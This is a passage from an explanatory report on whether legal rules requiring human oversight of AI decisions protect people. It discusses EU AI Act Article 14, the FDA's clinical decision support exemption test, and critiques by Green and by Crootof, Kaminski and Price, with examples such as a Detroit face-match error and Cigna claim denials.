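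The law names a psychological bias, which is unusual and shows that legislators didn't assume a person in charge would catch errors. But awareness of the bias may not be enough, since even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice contained errors. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors those overseers catch.

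When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this requirement disproportionate. Two people comparing the same faces may also make the same mistake, as the program and the contractor did in Detroit.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

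### The American test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress exempted some software that only advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let professionals "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations to diagnose or treat a patient.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains what such a review requires. Developers should describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they built it on and how it performed in testing. The software should also show which facts about the patient it used and whether any important ones were missing. Doctors also need time to study the basis of a recommendation, which they don't have when they must act at once.

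For example, suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because a blood test shows poor kidney function, and cites the guideline it followed. A doctor can check the test result and read the guideline. If the program only displays "lower the dose", she can agree or disagree, but she can't review the reasons for the recommendation.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a medical device, so the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Software that analyses medical images never qualifies for the exemption, so mammography programs are devices however well their results are explained.

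The test is more specific than a rule that somebody must approve each output, and it would exclude some arrangements in which approval can only be a formality. But it concerns only what the software allows a doctor to do, whether or not she does it. GPT-4's lists of five diagnoses included justifications, for example, but radiologists still often gave a wrong diagnosis.

### Whether oversight rules protect people

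Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He found that they rely on abilities people mostly don't have, according to the available research. He argues that these policies can do harm because they make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer doubts about a risk score by promising that an official will make the final decision, then blame that official if something goes wrong.

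Green's proposal keeps people involved in these decisions. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve the algorithm's use. For example, an agency would have to test whether its staff notice wrong suggestions instead of just asserting that they will.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several purposes of human review besides catching errors, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the person it affects with dignity, and making somebody accountable for it. A person who has lost a benefit or been refused a loan needs somebody who can hear an objection and change the result. That reviewer may be valuable even if she seldom spots an error unprompted.

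This reply is strongest for appeals, because the affected person can supply facts that neither the algorithm nor the first reviewer had. Osorio showed that he wasn't at the bank, and van Terheyden got a doctor outside Cigna to consider his case. But appeals correct errors slowly and incompletely. Lipps wrote that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without anyone interviewing her. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If patients appealed wrong denials at that rate, about 95 of every 100 would stand even if every appeal succeeded.

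The reply is weaker where accountability means only that somebody gets the blame. Holm and colleagues argue that a doctor usually would not be negligent if she followed advice from a system she rightly believes is better than she is. Her patient may then struggle to work out whether to sue the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer, and may get nothing. They think this strengthens the case for no-fault compensation, as in New Zealand, where patients can be paid for an unexpected treatment injury without proving fault. Critics object that such schemes weaken the deterrent effect of being sued.
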